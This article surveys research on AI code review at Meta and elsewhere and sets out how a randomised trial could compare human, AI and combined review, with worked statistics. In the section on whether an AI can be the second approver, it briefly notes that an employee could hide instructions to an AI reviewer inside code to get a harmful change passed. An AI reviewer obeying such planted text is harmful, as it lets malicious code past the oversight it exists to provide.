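Meta has automated the approval of code changes that look safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that puts most changes through three checks. Fixed rules first exclude certain kinds of code. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in software that is in use. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. It must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code. Changes that show any sign of risk go to a person.

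The rules depend on who submitted the change. Meta has a coding agent that follows standard sets of instructions to do routine jobs. To qualify, a set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reverts, and it can produce only a limited number of changes a day. Changes from the most trusted sets can merge without human review if their risk scores are in the safest 50%.

Employees write many of their changes with AI help. By default, they can merge only the safest 5% of all employee-submitted changes immediately and have a person review them afterwards. Changes in this group that pass stricter checks need no human review.

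RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that the system reduces the review bottleneck without making production less safe.

The comparison can't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do, because RADAR handles changes that already looked safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes contain 6 of them and the other 900 contain 4. Before any review, a flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

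Routing fails in the same example because 4 of the 10 harmful changes look safe. The one-line change that Anthropic's reviewer flagged as breaking authentication looked routine too. Adams and colleagues seem to say in a footnote that Meta's experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, human review of those changes would have taken time without preventing any of the incidents, though the experts were judging in hindsight.

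A person can also decide which changes need human review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a named person make that decision after looking at the AI's review of each change. If each decision took two minutes, 1,000 changes would take about 33 hours.

Human reviewers have their own biases about what is safe, though. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four code changes, two of which the researchers had labelled as AI-assisted. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the AI label did not. Seniority is a poor guide to whether code is safe when an agent wrote it and the senior engineer may not have read it.

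### Reviewing design and intent

Many developers already spend less of their review time on individual lines. In *Level Up!*, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most with unusually heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample in July and August 2026. They analysed 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people they invited. They don't name the company they studied, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

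Of the 322 respondents who answered a question about their role, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Most (56%) also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

Interviewees gave two reasons for the shift. Some trusted AI to deal with small faults, which left them free to think about design. Others had so many changes to review that they no longer had time for details. The survey suggests that the second reason is common. Among reviewers, 47% said it was now more common for them to be less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said it was less common. In addition, 40% said they found subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they found it less often.

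*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that compares what the developer wanted with what the coding agent did. One model works out the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent and related documents, without seeing the code. Another summarises the code without seeing the conversation. A third compares the two and scores the "drift", such as an ignored instruction or an unrequested addition. The system also highlights the few parts of the change that most need a person's attention.

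Suppose a developer asks for a five-second limit on how long an app waits for another service. If the agent also rewrites the login page, the drift score should be high. But if the agent confuses milliseconds with seconds and sets a limit of 5,000 seconds, the summary may still be that the code adds a time limit, and the score could stay low.

On 118 changes, the drift scores agreed closely with those of human annotators. Maddila and colleagues also report that no defects have been attributed to changes that their own authors reviewed with the system's help. That is encouraging, but a defect can be attributed to a change only after somebody notices it and traces it there. The highlights could also anchor people, as AI comments do, by drawing their attention away from code that isn't highlighted.

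Reviewing only at a high level may also become harder over time. Some practitioners whose views Agarwal and colleagues collected warn that shallow reviews leave people knowing too little about the codebase to review it well later.

### Sampling merged changes

Reading a sample lets a team track quality with a fixed amount of work. In the example, people read 50 merged changes a day, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. If 2% of merged changes contain a serious defect and readers catch half of the defects in their sample, they will find about 10 a month. If they started finding 20, the team would know that something had gone wrong with the code or the AI reviewer.

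The sample prevents very little harm by itself, because people never read 95% of the changes and the defects they do find are already in the merged code. That may be acceptable if the team can undo a bad change within minutes, but not if the change deletes customers' data. A sample of this size would also usually miss a kind of defect that occurs once in 10,000 changes, however serious it is.

### Whether AI review lightens the load

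AI review was already routine at the company that Newman and colleagues studied. Of the survey respondents, 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Asked about its effects, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower.

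Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

The tool could still be helping, since the busiest reviewers have the most reason to adopt it. One interviewee built a review agent after finding that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The table uses invented figures to illustrate a case where AI review makes everyone less likely to struggle, but most of the people who use it have heavy loads.

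| | AI users who struggle to keep up | Non-users who struggle to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Light load | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 50 (50%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

AI users do better at each level of load but worse overall. In the real survey, most non-users were probably also getting some help from the AI bots, which makes any benefit harder to see. The survey also can't show that AI review reduces the load. A randomised trial could settle this by giving the tool to some reviewers and not to others with similar loads.

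Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to the review process had helped most. These were the most popular changes that didn't specifically involve AI reviewers.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% |
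| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for instance with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |

Respondents' highest-rated strategy for using AI reviewers was to run an AI review before the human one, and 69% had used it or seen it used. Like the two most popular strategies for authors, it moves work from the human reviewer to the author or to tools.

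These are opinions about what helped, not measurements of time or defects. Widely used strategies also had more chances to be chosen. Only 12% of respondents had come across review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10% put them in their top two.

Respondents had no good solution to over-reliance on AI. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% found at least half the time that the AI's comments had missed important issues.

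### Who answers for an approved change

When a person wrote the code and a colleague approved it, both had some responsibility for the result. When AI does part of each job, people can more easily leave the responsibility to someone else. One developer told Newman and colleagues about reviewing changes whose authors passed the comments straight to their agents, so the reviewer ended up coaching the AI. Another avoided running AI review on colleagues' changes because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying all of its output.

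OWASP holds the developer who approves the code accountable, while Debian holds the contributor accountable. Meta mostly relies on the author. To use RADAR, an employee must be part of an on-call rotation, and the employee decides whether to merge. For the coding agent's routine jobs, Meta can block a set of instructions that causes incidents, but it is less clear which person is accountable for those jobs.

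Making a person responsible for code changes doesn't help much if they have no time to review them. Someone who spends eight hours a day judging the AI's findings, at 1.5 findings per change and 5 minutes per finding, gets through 64 changes. A company could hold that person responsible for all 64, but they would have read only the parts the AI flagged.

#### Whether an AI can be the second person

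Many companies require a second person to approve every change, both to catch mistakes and to stop one employee from secretly adding harmful code. An AI reviewer can help catch mistakes, limited by the share of them it detects, but it is a weak substitute for a second person in stopping a dishonest employee. That employee could hide instructions to the AI in the code, or resubmit variations until one passed, without any colleague seeing the change.

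Companies differ on whether their AI reviewers approve code changes. Anthropic's doesn't. Meta's does, except for code that requires additional reviews or falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on the reliability of companies' financial reports. The AI reviewer at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also approved changes, under a policy introduced late in the study.

Coding agents also complicate the rule that two people must check each change. If a developer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, the records may list the agent as author and the developer as reviewer, although only one person was involved. To follow the rule, a company would have to count the developer as the author and ask somebody else to approve the change.

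### Who bears the cost in open-source projects

A company pays both the people who write its code and the people who review it, so it has a reason to weigh one cost against the other. In an open-source project, a stranger can take minutes to generate a change that a volunteer then spends an hour checking.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written changes. Respondents didn't reject code just because AI had written it. They were willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with project-specific reasons and evidence beyond automated tests, and had a responsive contributor who would maintain it after it was merged. If these were missing, the reviewer had to do the work instead, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

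Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Stricter rules can discourage newcomers, who have no track record to earn them the benefit of the doubt. In an older study that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up nearly half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code but many people who might have become maintainers. Rahman and colleagues also cite Afroz and colleagues, who estimate that projects now merge one-time contributors' work 18% less often than they would have without AI-generated contributions.

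AI review could save volunteers some time, but someone has to pay for it. At Anthropic's March price, a project that receives 20 pull requests a day would pay $300 to $500 a day. The project could instead ask contributors to run an AI review and fix what it finds before they submit. Maintainers would then need a way to check whether contributors had done so. An engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed has the same rule for employees and reruns the AI review to see who has followed it.

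## How to measure which arrangement lets fewer defects through

Most studies of code review test one kind of reviewer at a time, and each study uses different code. To find out which arrangement lets fewer defects through, researchers would have to run human-only, AI-only and combined review on comparable changes, then search the merged code from each equally hard for the defects that review missed.

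### A trial of the three arrangements

In the simplest version, a company randomly assigns each AI-written change to one kind of review. Each group, or arm, then has about the same mix of easy and hard changes, so a large difference in escaped defects would have to come from the review.

The company would do the same with human-written changes as controls. Suppose human-only review leaves an escaped defect in 10% of changes, whoever wrote them, while AI-only review leaves one in 6% of human-written changes and 10% of AI-written ones. The AI reviewer does better than people on human-written code but no better on AI-written code, as we would expect if it tended to miss the same mistakes the AI writer makes. Without the controls, the researchers would see only the tie at 10%.

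Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written and human-written code also contain different kinds of defects, so the controls can't prove that shared mistakes are the reason. Developers also tend to give agents routine work, so each task should be randomly assigned to an agent or a person.

Assigning changes one by one would make human-only review look better in the trial than in practice. If a team sends a third of its changes to AI-only review, for example, its human reviewers have a shorter queue than if they had to read everything. Assigning whole teams avoids this, because each team uses one arrangement for all its changes and its reviewers face the full load.

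The company would also have to stop authors on human-only teams from running an AI reviewer before they submit, since that comes close to combined review. It would have to exclude code that is too dangerous for AI-only review, such as code that sets doses in a medical device, so the result wouldn't apply to that code.

### What to count

The main outcome is how many defects escape review. Auditors would search a random sample of merged changes from each arm, using the same tools and time limit, without knowing which arm a change came from. The researchers would also count any defects that users and developers report over the following months.

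A misspelled message matters less than lost customer data, so the count should give more weight to serious defects. Suppose one arm lets through 30 minor defects and 1 serious one, and another lets through 12 minor and 4 serious. If a serious defect counts as ten minor ones, the first arm is better, with a score of 40 against 52. If it counts as five, the second is better, with 32 against 35. The researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see any results, and publish the unweighted counts too.

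People and models also disagree about severity. Yang and colleagues compared a language model's severity labels with human ones and found agreement of 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.90 when they reduced the labels to two levels, so a trial might do best with only "serious" and "minor".

A reviewer who rejects everything lets no defects through, so the auditors should also examine a sample of rejected changes to see how many correct ones each arrangement blocked.

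Human hours should include the time authors spend answering comments and the time people spend fixing defects that review missed. Otherwise an arrangement could appear to save time by postponing work. The cost in money is wages plus AI fees.

Delay is easier to measure than defects. The first experiment in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* lasted only five weeks, long enough for Meta to detect a 5.5% increase in review time.

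### Equal output and equal cost

The best arrangement may depend on whether the arms merge the same number of changes or spend the same amount of money. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Cost per change | Cost of 1,000 changes | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only review | $60 | $60,000 | 100 |
| AI-only review | $20 | $20,000 | 90 |
| Combined review | $80 | $80,000 | 70 |

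At equal output, combined review lets the fewest defects through, but it costs $80,000, four times as much as AI-only review. With the same budget, a team that uses AI-only review would have $60,000 left for more tests, a second AI reviewer or a security audit of the merged code. If this extra checking caught a third of the 90 remaining defects, 60 would escape, fewer than with combined review. A team that uses human-only review would have $20,000 left, enough to give its reviewers a third more time per change.

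The equal-output comparison shows how much each kind of review catches. The equal-cost comparison is more useful to a company deciding what to pay for, but its result depends on how the leftover money is spent in each arm. The supporters of each arrangement should decide in advance how to spend it.

Researchers have to control for output because AI review can change it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that maintainers of open-source projects reviewed about 10% more pull requests after they started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer. When more changes go through review, more defects can escape in total even if fewer escape per change, as with the invented team that doubled its output.

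The choice of denominator can change the result substantially. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared 18 of its developers in the 43 working days before and after it turned on an AI reviewer. Bugs per developer fell by about a fifth, from 2.7 to 2.2. But pull requests per developer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, so bugs per pull request fell by about 61%.

Neither figure is good evidence that the reviewer works. There was no control group, and the total fell only from about 49 bugs to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

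### What could distort the result

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the knowledge was and which model did the review. A trial that planted only textbook mistakes could therefore make AI-only review look almost perfect. Researchers can reduce this problem by reintroducing bugs that developers once made by accident.

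Natural defects can take years to appear. A leap-year mistake that a team merges in March 2026 may do no harm until February 2028. People also find defects mainly where they look, so a fault in a shop's checkout page may bring complaints within an hour, while the same fault in an annual report may go unnoticed until somebody runs the report. This could make combined review look worse than it is, if people who have read the code are better at noticing its defects later. Auditing every arm equally reduces this bias.

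Once someone reports a defect, researchers have to work out which change caused it. A common method picks the change that last touched the faulty lines, but that change may have only tidied up code that already contained the bug. Yang and colleagues used a language model to filter out such errors. When they checked 40 bugs from their finished collection by hand, 3 were still unsuitable.

How often developers act on a reviewer's comments doesn't show how often the comments are correct. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 22,000 AI comments in 178 repositories. Developers were more likely to change their code after comments that were short, contained a code snippet or came from a manually requested review.

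At the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of AI comments as resolved, yet most of the practitioners surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people.

Records of who wrote the code are often unreliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* relied on the company's own label for AI-written changes, and its researchers couldn't see how the company applied it. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of their study, but regard this as a minimum. If a third of the "human-written" controls were AI-written, any measured difference between the two groups would shrink by a third.

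A trial can avoid this by recording who does each task from the start. But reviewers shouldn't see that record, because Khojah and colleagues found that people spend longer looking at code when they believe AI wrote it.

Without random assignment, harder changes tend to get more human review, which can make human review look harmful. The changes that Meta merges automatically cause few incidents partly because Meta picks ones that look safe. Human review can also look more effective than it is, since a careful team may both write better code and review more of it.

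Random assignment deals with both problems only if the researchers count each change in the arm it was assigned to. If a manager sees an alarming change in the AI-only arm and asks a colleague to read it, it should still count as AI-only. A change that someone in the human-only arm approved without reading should still count as human-only, because such approvals are part of how human review works in practice.

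The models may change during the trial. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best catch rate rose by half in five months, so the results of a year-long trial could describe a reviewer that nobody uses any more. New models can also miss bugs that older ones caught, and in some of their comparisons such regressions came to 8.9%. Researchers can run all the arms at once, keep the model fixed for a few months at a time, and report each period separately.

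Finally, researchers often use a language model to decide whether a reviewer found a real defect, because people can't check thousands of findings. A judge that shares the reviewer's blind spots may accept its false alarms and overlook the defects it missed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models under test. For one research question, it also drafted the reference answers, helped label the reviews and settled disagreements, and no person checked the labels.

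This may not have affected the result, but readers can't tell. Yang and colleagues used a safer method, taking a vote among three models from different companies. The verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 40. A failing test that reproduces the defect is better evidence than any model's vote.

### How many changes the trial needs

Suppose 10% of changes have an escaped defect under one arrangement and 7% under another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the significance level). The number of changes needed in each arm is approximately

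(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For shares of 10% and 7%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or 1,350 changes per arm.

This assumes that changes are independent. But changes by the same team share the same people, codebase and tests, so if one has a defect, the others are more likely to have one too. The intra-team correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if changes from one team are no more alike than changes from different teams, and 1 if, in every team, either all changes have a defect or none do.

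If the trial assigns whole teams and each contributes *m* changes, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between changes from the same team. With 20 changes per team and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each arm needs about 2,630 changes from 132 teams.

| What the trial has to detect | Changes per arm if independent | Changes per arm with 20 per team and ρ = 0.05 |
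|---|---|---|
| A fall from 10% to 7% | 1,350 | 2,630 |
| The same fall, with a stricter threshold because there are three pairs of arms to compare | 1,800 | 3,510 |
| The same fall, if the researchers discover only half of the defective changes | 2,840 | 5,540 |

For the first row of the table, the researchers need at least 68 teams per arm, no matter how many changes each team contributes. The human-written controls double the total, and the researchers would need still more changes to tell whether AI-only review works differently on AI-written and human-written code.

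Few companies have hundreds of teams. A smaller company could have each team use all three arrangements in random order, for a month or two each. Comparing each team with itself would mostly cancel out lasting differences between teams. But habits could carry over from one period to the next. A reviewer who has come to rely on AI comments may need a while to read carefully without them.

### A result that disappeared

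*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a result that looked significant until Kwon corrected for related observations. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran four versions of AI review three times on each file, giving 24 results per version. One version reviewed the code a single time and found the planted defect in 14 of 24 runs, while another took a second look and found it in 22.

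A standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.017, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so Kwon could have published the difference as a discovery.

The test assumed 24 independent results, but repeated runs on the same file usually gave the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, either all three runs found the defect or none did. Kwon therefore recalculated, counting each file once. The second look did better on five files and tied on the other three. If neither version were better, the same one would do better on all five files 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or 6.25%, so the result was no longer significant.

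The *p*-value for a second apparent success, against an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon had also made four comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would have a low *p*-value by chance. After a correction for that as well, the lowest of the four *p*-values was 0.25.

Most of the original gap probably came from the first look, not the second. Two of the versions used identical prompts for their first look, yet one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. The second look then added only two more runs to the 20.

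Eight files are too few to detect a moderate effect, so these results don't show that a second look is useless. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) similarly reports that a structured AI review fully identified two of eight known defects while an unstructured one identified none, but that this advantage didn't hold up in independent sessions. Larger studies can also give misleading results if they count sessions instead of the code under review. Song, who tested a second model as a reviewer in 900 sessions, avoided this problem by using the 30 works as the unit of analysis.

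### Rare, severe failures

Severe failures are rare, so measuring a reduction in them takes a much larger trial. Detecting a drop from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 changes per arm, but detecting the same relative drop from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000 takes about 148,000, even before allowing for changes being grouped by team. Even if none of 1,350 changes causes a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 450.

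*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. A company of that size could fill three arms of 148,000 changes each within weeks. The invented company with 1,000 changes a day would need 444 days.

Incident retrospectives avoid the wait by using failures that have already happened. Researchers trace each incident to the change that caused it, restore the repository to its state at the time, and ask reviewers to examine the change. The reviewers shouldn't know that the change caused an incident, and the researchers should mix in harmless changes to measure false alarms. The unnamed company can already trace some of its outages to a single change.

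Company retrospectives that rerun only an AI reviewer can't compare it fairly with people, for the same reason that Sashiko's test on bugs people had missed couldn't. For a fair comparison, new human reviewers would have to examine the same changes. Retrospectives are also likely to leave out failures caused by several changes together.

Severe defects are rare, so researchers can plant, or "seed", extra ones in ordinary work to have enough to study, then remove them before release. Suppose agents introduce a severe defect in 2 of every 1,000 changes. If review catches 50% of these defects, 1 per 1,000 changes escapes, and if it catches 65%, 0.7 escape. To tell these two catch rates apart, researchers need about 170 seeded defects per arm, instead of 148,000 ordinary changes.

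Planting defects in code to test reviewers works only if the planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones. Defects that caused past incidents are a good source, because they were severe and at least one set of checks missed them. Reviewers would also have to agree to the tests, and knowing about the tests might make them more careful than usual.

### What each kind of study can answer

| Design | What it can answer | What it can't |
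|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (records of reviews, merges and reverts) | How coverage, workload and delay changed | How many defects nobody noticed, and usually whether review made the difference |
| Retrospective | Whether a reviewer would have caught past failures | How it compares with the checks that let them through |
| Planted defects | What share of known defects a reviewer finds, and how far two reviewers overlap | Whether natural defects are as easy to find |
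| Benchmark of past bugs or failing code | Which AI reviewer does best on the same examples | How the reviewer affects a team's everyday work |
| Survey | How people experience review and what they say they do | How many defects escape |
| Randomised trial | Which arrangement lets fewer defects through in the teams studied | How often very rare failures happen, and what later models would do |

A benchmark also depends on accurate labels. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) evaluates AI reviewers on 360 issues, each with one patch that passed its tests and one that failed. The paper cautions that these test results aren't a complete judgement of security, maintainability or correctness.

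### The closest comparisons so far

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI-written changes to all three arrangements and counted the defects that escaped. Companies do run randomised trials of their development tools, though. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such trials, in which a random selection of developers got an AI coding assistant. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers the estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The trials also tested writing code rather than reviewing it.

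Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) set up randomised trials in live systems to test whether more qualified reviewers could review risky changes more thoroughly. They chose several kinds of measure in advance, including "guardrail" metrics, which must not get worse while the main one improves. In a trial of the three arrangements, delay and wrongly blocked changes could serve as guardrails. But their experiment only varied which people reviewed a change and did not compare people with AI.

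The experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes closest to comparing human-only with combined review on defects. People who started from an AI review didn't find more of the severe problems. But the experiment was small and had no AI-only arm. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a field experiment at a Swedish company. The experiment used real changes, but it compared two ways of adding AI, and did so by developer preference.

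Xu and colleagues have much more data, but the AI reviewer wasn't randomly assigned. They compared 689 maintainers who started using Copilot's reviewer with 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. People still made the final decision, so the study roughly compares human-only review with combined human and AI review. After adoption, each pull request had about 14% more review comments, on top of the 10% rise in the number of pull requests.

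Xu and colleagues compared pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with all those it hadn't, whoever submitted them. Reviewed pull requests from human accounts merged slightly faster, at a rate about 4% higher, but the rate for bot accounts was about 21% lower. Both groups were measured against the same mix of pull requests, so the bot result may partly reflect how bots' pull requests differ from people's. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, and the study doesn't identify which human accounts used AI to write code.

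Xu and colleagues treat merging as a rough sign of quality, but a faster merge could mean either better code or a less careful check. They didn't count escaped defects. Their results suggest that a trial should last more than a month, because pull requests from human accounts surged in the first month after adoption, then fell below the level in the comparison group, while those from bots kept rising.
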